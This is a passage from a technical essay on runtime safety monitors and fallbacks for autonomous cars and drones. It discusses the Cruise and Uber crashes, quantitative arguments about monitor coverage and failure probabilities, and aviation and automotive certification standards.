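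A real-time operating system would help with the deadlines. De Niza and colleagues use one to guarantee time for their drone's last-moment hover command. If a program should need at most C milliseconds and the hover command takes E, the operating system reserves C + E and interrupts the program after C if it is still running. If the program produces its answer later, that answer relies on old sensor readings, and the designer has to decide whether to discard it. The default command must also suit the danger. Hovering, for example, doesn't move a drone out of the way of an approaching aircraft.

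### An unsafe fallback: the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi couldn't stop in time and hit her too. It then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over, as Autoblog (2023) reports.

Cruise described the cause in a recall filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. After a collision, one part of the software selected the car's response based on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. In this crash, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, according to the recall notice quoted in TechYes' *Cruise recall 950 driverless cars pedestrian crash injury* (2023). According to the filing, the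 fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

The car's response resembled a safety envelope because special software replaced normal driving with a maneuver meant to reduce risk. But a rule that chooses a maneuver from the type of collision isn't a verified envelope. Verification would have required showing that pulling over was safe in every state in which the software could choose it, including with a person under the car. The crash therefore shows how a fallback can cause harm, but it doesn't contradict any safety proof.

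A safer rule would keep the car stationary until its sensors confirm that nobody is underneath or in the way. But the sensors may not cover the area under the car, and a stationary car on a fast road may be hit from behind. No single maneuver is safe everywhere, so engineers have to verify each one for a stated set of starting conditions and give the monitor a reliable way to detect those conditions.

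Testing alone would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the 3/N rule, testers would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million miles.

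### Disabled protection: the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had modified for automated driving hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. The system kept changing its classification. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking, so the system didn't recognize that she was moving into the car's path. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to NTSB findings reported by Smart Cities Dive.

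The car was then moving at 40 miles per hour, or about 18 m/s, and was about 21 metres from the point of impact. If it could brake at 7 m/s², it needed about 23 metres to stop. Full braking at that moment would have cut its speed at impact to roughly 10 miles per hour.

The car didn't brake hard because Uber had disabled two protections. According to Streetsblog USA, it had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which it said was incompatible with its own system at the time. *Blind Spot* reports that the developers had also disabled the automated system's emergency braking and steering because they were known to behave erratically. Avoiding false alarms is reasonable, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, but disabling both protections left the human operator as the only fallback in an emergency. She was looking away from the road, and the system alerted her only about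 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The Uber case involved something less like a verified envelope than the Cruise crash did. Uber had disabled emergency functions, and the fallback, an inattentive person, was not verified. But operators have a reason to switch off any monitor that intervenes unnecessarily too often, including a verified one, and switching it off removes its guarantees.

An envelope would only have needed to detect that some object could move into the lane before the car could stop, without identifying the object as a woman. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, so braking at 1.6 m/s² from the first detection would have stopped it in time. Braking gently for an uncertain danger also makes a false alarm less harmful. But a car that brakes for every object that might enter its lane would drive very slowly in a city.

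Better perception reduces this problem. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own claim about a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

### Conflicting limits

Two monitors can each be correct and still require incompatible actions. Andersson, de Niz and Moreno (2019) demonstrated this in *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, using two small drones that people flew with game controllers. One enforcer (their term for a monitor that replaces unsafe commands) kept each drone inside a virtual fence. Another kept the drones apart by pushing one away when the other approached.

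A proof that some command always keeps a drone inside a fence and a separate proof that some command always keeps it away from another drone don't show that a single command does both. Suppose drone A hovers 5 metres inside the fence and has to stay at least 3 metres from drone B, which flies towards it and the fence at 2 m/s. Drone A retreats at the same speed, reaches the fence after 2.5 seconds, and then has to either leave the permitted area or let B come too close.

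Andersson and colleagues resolve conflicts by ranking the enforcers:

1. If every enforcer allows the planner's command, the drone executes it.
2. If not, the software looks for another command that they all allow.
3. If no such command exists, the software drops the lowest-ranked enforcer and tries again with the rest.

In their flights, when the fence ranked above separation, the retreating drone stopped at the fence and the other drone came too close. When separation ranked higher, the drone crossed the fence. The ranking therefore only determines which limit the system breaks. Crossing a fence around an empty field is probably better than a collision, but the choice is harder if the fence protects a crowd or an airport. A fixed ranking may therefore be wrong in some places where the drone flies.

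Engineers can avoid the conflict by computing one safe region for both limits together. If B is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 1 metre to stop, so it has to start braking at least 4 metres from the fence to leave A its 3 metres. The joint region excludes states in which B is closer than 4 metres at that speed, even though each enforcer alone would accept some of them.

This solution requires control over both drones, or a reliable bound on what the other one will do. It also requires much more computation, because the joint problem includes the state variables of both drones. Ranking may then be the only practical option. If so, the designer should not claim that both limits always hold.

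### Hazards missing from the specification

A proof covers only the hazards that someone wrote into the specification. The delivery robot of Aniculaesei and colleagues had to satisfy passive safety, which forbids collisions while the robot is moving. A robot that stops directly in front of an oncoming forklift meets this requirement. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. In the Cruise crash, much of the danger came after the first impact, when a rule that only forbids collisions would no longer have helped.

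Or lists what a monitor should check before a robot acts on a proposal from a large neural network. Physical feasibility, which includes collision checks, is only one item. The monitor should also check whether:

- the instruction itself is acceptable
- the state estimate is reliable enough
- the robot may perform the action in that place and at that stage of the task
- the action will remain safe over the relevant period
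- a suitable fallback is available
- engineers will be able to reconstruct the decision afterwards.

A literature review by Or, the founder and chief executive of a company called STATE16, surveyed eleven areas of research and found none that covers the whole list. As a literature review, it doesn't measure how often each omission causes harm, but the list is still useful for finding gaps. For example, a collision envelope may allow a robot to carry a load into a closed area, or to brake so hard that the load falls on someone.

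Designers can add a limit for each hazard they find, but they cannot show that the list is complete. Each new limit also shrinks the safe region and may conflict with the others. To let engineers study near misses and add missing limits, Or recommends recording the proposal, estimated state, active limits, evidence, monitor's decision and fallback for every action. But the record contains only what the system measured. If a robot has no sensor for its load, an emergency stop that throws the load onto the floor will be recorded as a success.

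## How much risk reduction can a safety case claim, and what do certification rules accept?

An envelope that sometimes fails can still reduce risk, and a developer who wants to put a vehicle into service has to argue by how much. The usual form for this is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the planner makes unsafe proposals at a rate of r per hour, they get past the monitor at a rate of

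r × P(the monitor misses the proposal, given that this planner made it).

Suppose the planner makes one unsafe proposal every thousand hours, so r is 10⁻³ per hour. If the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, unsafe proposals get past it at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If it misses one in ten, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times higher. The monitor's conditional coverage, the share of this planner's unsafe proposals that it catches, is 99.9% in the first case and 90% in the second. A developer who tested the monitor only on unsafe proposals from other sources doesn't know which case applies.

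The formula leaves out accidents caused by fallback failures and by needless interventions. If the fallback fails in one of every 1,000 handovers that follow an unsafe proposal, that adds about 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. A needless intervention can cause a rear-end crash, for example. If the monitor intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes an accident, that adds 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, ten times as many as the missed proposals in the first case.

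### Why the two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Planners and monitors tend to make more errors in the same conditions. Suppose the sun is low in 1% of driving hours. The planner makes one unsafe proposal per ten hours of low sun and none at other times, an average of 10⁻³ per driving hour. The monitor misses 10% of unsafe proposals in low sun and none at other times. In a test that spreads unsafe proposals evenly over all driving hours, it would miss one in 1,000. Multiplying the two averages gives 10⁻⁶ missed unsafe proposals per hour, but the true rate is 10⁻⁴, because all the unsafe proposals occur in low sun, when the monitor misses 10% of them.

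Software engineers met this problem when they tried to improve reliability by running two separately written programs, or channels, side by side. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are harder to handle than others, so a failure of one channel makes a failure of the other more likely. If the channels fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, the probability that both fail is

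p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B measure how difficult each situation is for each channel. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both. It is usually unknown and difficult to estimate, and it can be far larger than the product.

A developer can avoid this problem by measuring conditional coverage directly, but that takes a long time. By the 3/N rule, the monitor has to catch about 3,000 of the planner's unsafe proposals in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. At one unsafe proposal per thousand hours, collecting them takes three million hours, which is as long as it would take to show directly that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Inserting faults in a simulator produces unsafe proposals much faster, but the result depends on how well the chosen faults match the planner's real mistakes.

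### A complex channel and a simple one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The idea came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two channels, the primary and secondary protection systems, could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, or occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that engineers might have claimed it had no design faults.

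A channel is perfect in this sense if it never has a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system is safe if A works or B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
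3. B's perfection is a fixed property that doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand.
4. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

The third step allows the multiplication because a difficult demand can make two channels fail together but can't change whether a channel is perfect.

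Littlewood and Rushby also adapt the argument to systems in which one channel does all the work and a monitor watches it, as in a safety envelope. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B,

where F_A is the planner's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. If F_A is 10⁻³ per hour, P_B is 10⁻³ and M₁ is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If a shared sensor causes a failure every 100,000 hours, M₁ alone is 10⁻⁵, and improving the monitor's code hardly helps.

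The product F_A × P_B is an average over what the engineers don't know about the monitor. Suppose both figures are 10⁻³ and a fleet drives ten million hours. The expected number of missed failures is at most ten. But every vehicle has the same monitor, which has a 99.9% chance of being perfect and missing no failures. If it is imperfect, the fleet could have as many as 10,000 missed failures. A regulator may reasonably care about that possibility as well as the average.

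#### Doubts about the probabilities

Assessors don't know p_A or p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be related. If A fails in a test, for example, the engineers may have misunderstood the requirements, which would make B suspect too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one number, C, the probability that a problem common to both channels makes the system certain to fail. With P_A and P_B for the assessors' estimates, the bound for a two-channel system becomes

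C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If better engineering reduced P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. They argue that a simple monitor on an aircraft has so little in common with the software it watches that it can avoid this limit, provided M₁ is small. The argument is weaker for a self-driving car, whose planner and monitor must both detect pedestrians.

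Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, instead multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule doesn't limit how high that probability could be in the remaining 15% of cases.

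P_B is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a well-verified channel, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A particular monitor either is perfect or isn't, so they interpret the probability by imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced, and no one can count how many of those would be perfect. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which is easier to believe. Littlewood co-wrote both follow-up papers, so although they refine the method, neither is an independent check of it.

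#### Which monitors could be perfect?

A single failure in testing refutes a claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. This excludes many monitors used with randomized planners. A monitor that tests plans by random simulation will sometimes accept an unsafe one, so its P_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the planner's failure rate. The same is true of a learned monitor with known errors. A short program that checks a stored braking maneuver against a proven formula is a much better candidate.

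A correctly implemented monitor can also fail because its specification is wrong. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled several times in succession. Its monitoring software was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the software reset the bus, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

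Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure of how well a monitored quantity indicates danger, because the same quantity can be a better indicator in some situations than in others. In a car, P_B can cover the code that computes the stopping distance, but the risk that a camera misses a pedestrian needs a separate estimate and will often be larger.

### How retraining can lower a monitor's coverage

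Developers of learned planners retrain them often, and retraining may remove mainly the mistakes that the monitor would have caught anyway. Measuring the monitor's coverage once and multiplying it by each new planner's failure rate could therefore overstate how many failures the monitor catches.

Suppose a planner makes 1,000 unsafe proposals per million hours. Of these, 900 are of a kind that the monitor misses one time in 1,000, such as braking late for a visible obstacle, and 100 are of a kind that it misses half the time. About 51 get through, so coverage is 95%. Retraining then reduces the first kind to 100 and leaves the second unchanged. The planner now makes 80% fewer unsafe proposals, but about 50 still get through, and coverage is only 75%. A safety case that used the old coverage would predict about 10. If retraining also raised the second kind from 100 to 150, about 75 would get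 through, more than before retraining, even though the planner would make 75% fewer unsafe proposals.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They found no earlier study of the question. Their planner was a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning, and they saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The monitor used a separate sensor, a lidar, and no machine learning. It tracked obstacles in front of the car, estimated their relative speed and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close.

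Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips without the monitor, and a trip ended at the first crash. The researchers then replayed every trip with the monitor on. They allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. Coverage was the share of crashes the monitor prevented. The table gives averages over four levels of traffic.

| Version of the planner | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
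|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

Version 5 was the safest without the monitor, but with it, version 5 crashed 13% more often than version 2. A prediction for version 5 based on version 2's coverage would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual figure. The contrast was greatest with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road. Without the monitor, version 5 then crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often.

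The monitor made every version safer, and the vehicle was still safer with version 5 than with version 1. Even version 5 crashed about every 2.4 kilometres without the monitor, so the simulated cars were far from ready for the road. The five versions came from a single training run, so the experiment can't show how often retraining has this effect. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, and no later test seems to have been published. They conclude that developers have to test the planner and monitor together after every change to the planner, which takes far more work than testing each separately.

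### Why a worst-case proof is different

These results don't contradict the proofs that cover every planner, because the monitor in the experiment had no such proof. A monitor with a valid worst-case proof catches every unsafe proposal from any planner as long as the proof's assumptions hold, so retraining the planner can't lower the monitor's coverage below 100%. Wan and colleagues' planner-independent bound relies on this.

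When an assumption of the safety proof is false, the accident rate depends on the planner again. Suppose a car's brakes are weaker than the proof assumes in one of every 10,000 hours, and this causes an accident only if the car has to brake fully during that hour. If the two events are independent, a gentle planner that needs full braking once in 1,000 hours has an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a more aggressive planner that needs it once in ten hours has a rate of 10⁻⁵. The developer can claim 10⁻⁷ only for the gentle planner. To make a claim that covers every planner, the developer has to count each hour with weak brakes as a possible accident, which gives 10⁻⁴. This is a thousand times the gentle planner's rate, but the claim still holds after the planner is retrained.

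Under the two-channel argument, P_B stays the same when engineers retrain the planner, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. F_A changes, so engineers have to measure it again. They also have to check M₁, since a planner that drives more at night, for example, may expose a weakness in a shared camera more often.

### What belongs to the trusted part

With a monitor in place, the safety case depends less on the planner and more on the monitor's code, the fallback, the state estimate, the timing of checks and handovers, and the isolation of all these from the planner. The connection between the monitor and the fallback is just as important. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty. Two computers could move fuel between the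 tanks, and the aircraft used the one that appeared healthier, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the computer that alerts the crew ignored this warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby use this case to show that a shared mistake about which computer is healthy can disable both a system and its monitor.

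They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of waiting for a low level. This would have raised an alarm earlier, with little risk of a false one. The suggestion follows their general advice to take the monitored properties from the safety case. Complex software often meets its own detailed requirements while the system is in danger, so a monitor that checks only those requirements may not detect the danger.

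### The ASTM standard for runtime assurance

The most specific standard for this kind of design is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The drone committee of ASTM, a standards organization, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), this standard and its 2017 predecessor were the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026.

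The standard uses the term "complex function" for a component that hasn't gone through accepted aviation design assurance. Its examples include probabilistic and nondeterministic algorithms, so the term covers randomized planners as well as neural networks. Four other components must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. They are the monitor, the fallback (which the standard calls the recovery function), an input manager that checks incoming data for consistency, and a switch that passes on the output the monitor selects.

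A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how rigorously these four components must be developed. The standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, so a developer needs other evidence that the planner can't interfere with the monitor through a shared processor.

ASTM F3269-21 also defines coverage differently from Terrosi and colleagues, as the part of the operating domain in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. A safety case needs both figures, because a monitor could cover 99% of an aircraft's operating conditions and still miss most of a planner's unsafe proposals if the planner makes most of its mistakes in the other 1%.

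One stated benefit of the 2021 edition is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The worst-case proofs support this claim, but it is harder to justify for a monitor whose value depends on measured coverage, because an upgrade may reduce that coverage even if the four assured components don't change.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, builds on the ASTM architecture for an aircraft that uses cameras to taxi along a runway. The system has two neural networks with different weaknesses. If the active network performs poorly, the monitor switches to the other if it can do the job, and otherwise uses the fallback. This keeps the aircraft working normally for longer. But the monitor chooses between the networks partly from statistical maps, made in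 a simulator, of where each performs well. The safety case therefore depends partly on those maps being accurate, and engineers would have to redo them after retraining either network.

### What aviation authorities accept

Complying with F3269 does not give a developer legal permission to fly. The standard uses "shall" for what a developer must do to claim compliance and "should" for recommendations. The earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), describes itself as guidance for giving evidence to the civil aviation authority, which decides whether to grant permission. The 2021 edition notes that, at the time, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

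The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had some involvement in F3269, and one of its employees co-wrote Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' explanation of the thinking behind the second edition, but that doesn't amount to official acceptance. ASTM's *Revision of F3196-18 Standard Practice for Seeking Approval* describes a project to help manufacturers use the drone committee's standards to comply with Part 108, the FAA's rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, which were still a proposal when the project began. F3269 comes from the same committee, but the project description doesn't mention it by name.

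For large aircraft, the numerical target is the greatest obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby derive the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If ten systems can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, and none of these 100 failures should happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

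A monitor alone can't reduce the risk from an unreliable planner to this level. Even with a P_B of 10⁻⁴, the most optimistic value in the range that Littlewood and Rushby call credible, the planner may fail at most once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures must be rarer still. This supports Hobbs and colleagues' advice to have some confidence in the planner as well.

Aviation guidelines give credit for monitors. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the guidelines in use in 2012 suggested that a system requiring Level A, the highest level of assurance, could combine a Level A monitor with main software developed only to Level C. The main software still has to meet Level C, which a random tree search or a neural network may be unable to do.

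The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2021. He and Schumann list its main objectives for a camera-based landing system. Applicants should assess the safety of the whole system, control the quality of the training data, and provide quantifiable guarantees that the trained model generalizes to new inputs. They should then decide whether this evidence is sufficient or whether the system needs further "safety risk mitigation", such as a monitor with a fallback. Under the EASA guidance, the monitor compensates for gaps in the evidence about the neural network, whereas ASTM F3269 presents runtime assurance as a possible alternative to assuring the component at design time. A developer who relies on the monitor alone would therefore satisfy F3269 more easily than the EASA guidance.

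For US military aircraft, the main reference is MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria that each aircraft programme adapts to its own design. Wan and colleagues cite work that connects command-correcting filters to airworthiness certification. Such work can show which criteria a filter might help a neural controller meet, but the military authority still has to judge the evidence for each aircraft.

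### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, deals with hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) examines how a learned component could fit into the standard's 2018 edition and similar industrial standards. The paper classifies a safety monitor as a measure that provides assurance for the whole system, not as evidence that the learned software was developed reliably or gives reliable outputs. Developers can support those claims in other ways, for example by assessing the development process or by showing that the component is "proven in use". Proof from use is poorly suited to a frequently retrained planner, because the service record belongs to the earlier version.

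A car can also cause an accident without any fault, for example when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 21448, a separate standard, covers these hazards. An envelope for a self-driving car has to address both kinds of hazard. A corrupted memory cell in the monitor falls under the first standard, and a braking limit set too high for an icy road falls under the second.

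These ISO standards are not laws, although manufacturers may need to follow them to satisfy customers, courts or approval authorities. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is binding in the countries that apply it. It requires the system to carry out a minimum-risk maneuver if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, but a developer can comply without proving that a set of states is control invariant or measuring how many of the planner's unsafe proposals the monitor would catch.
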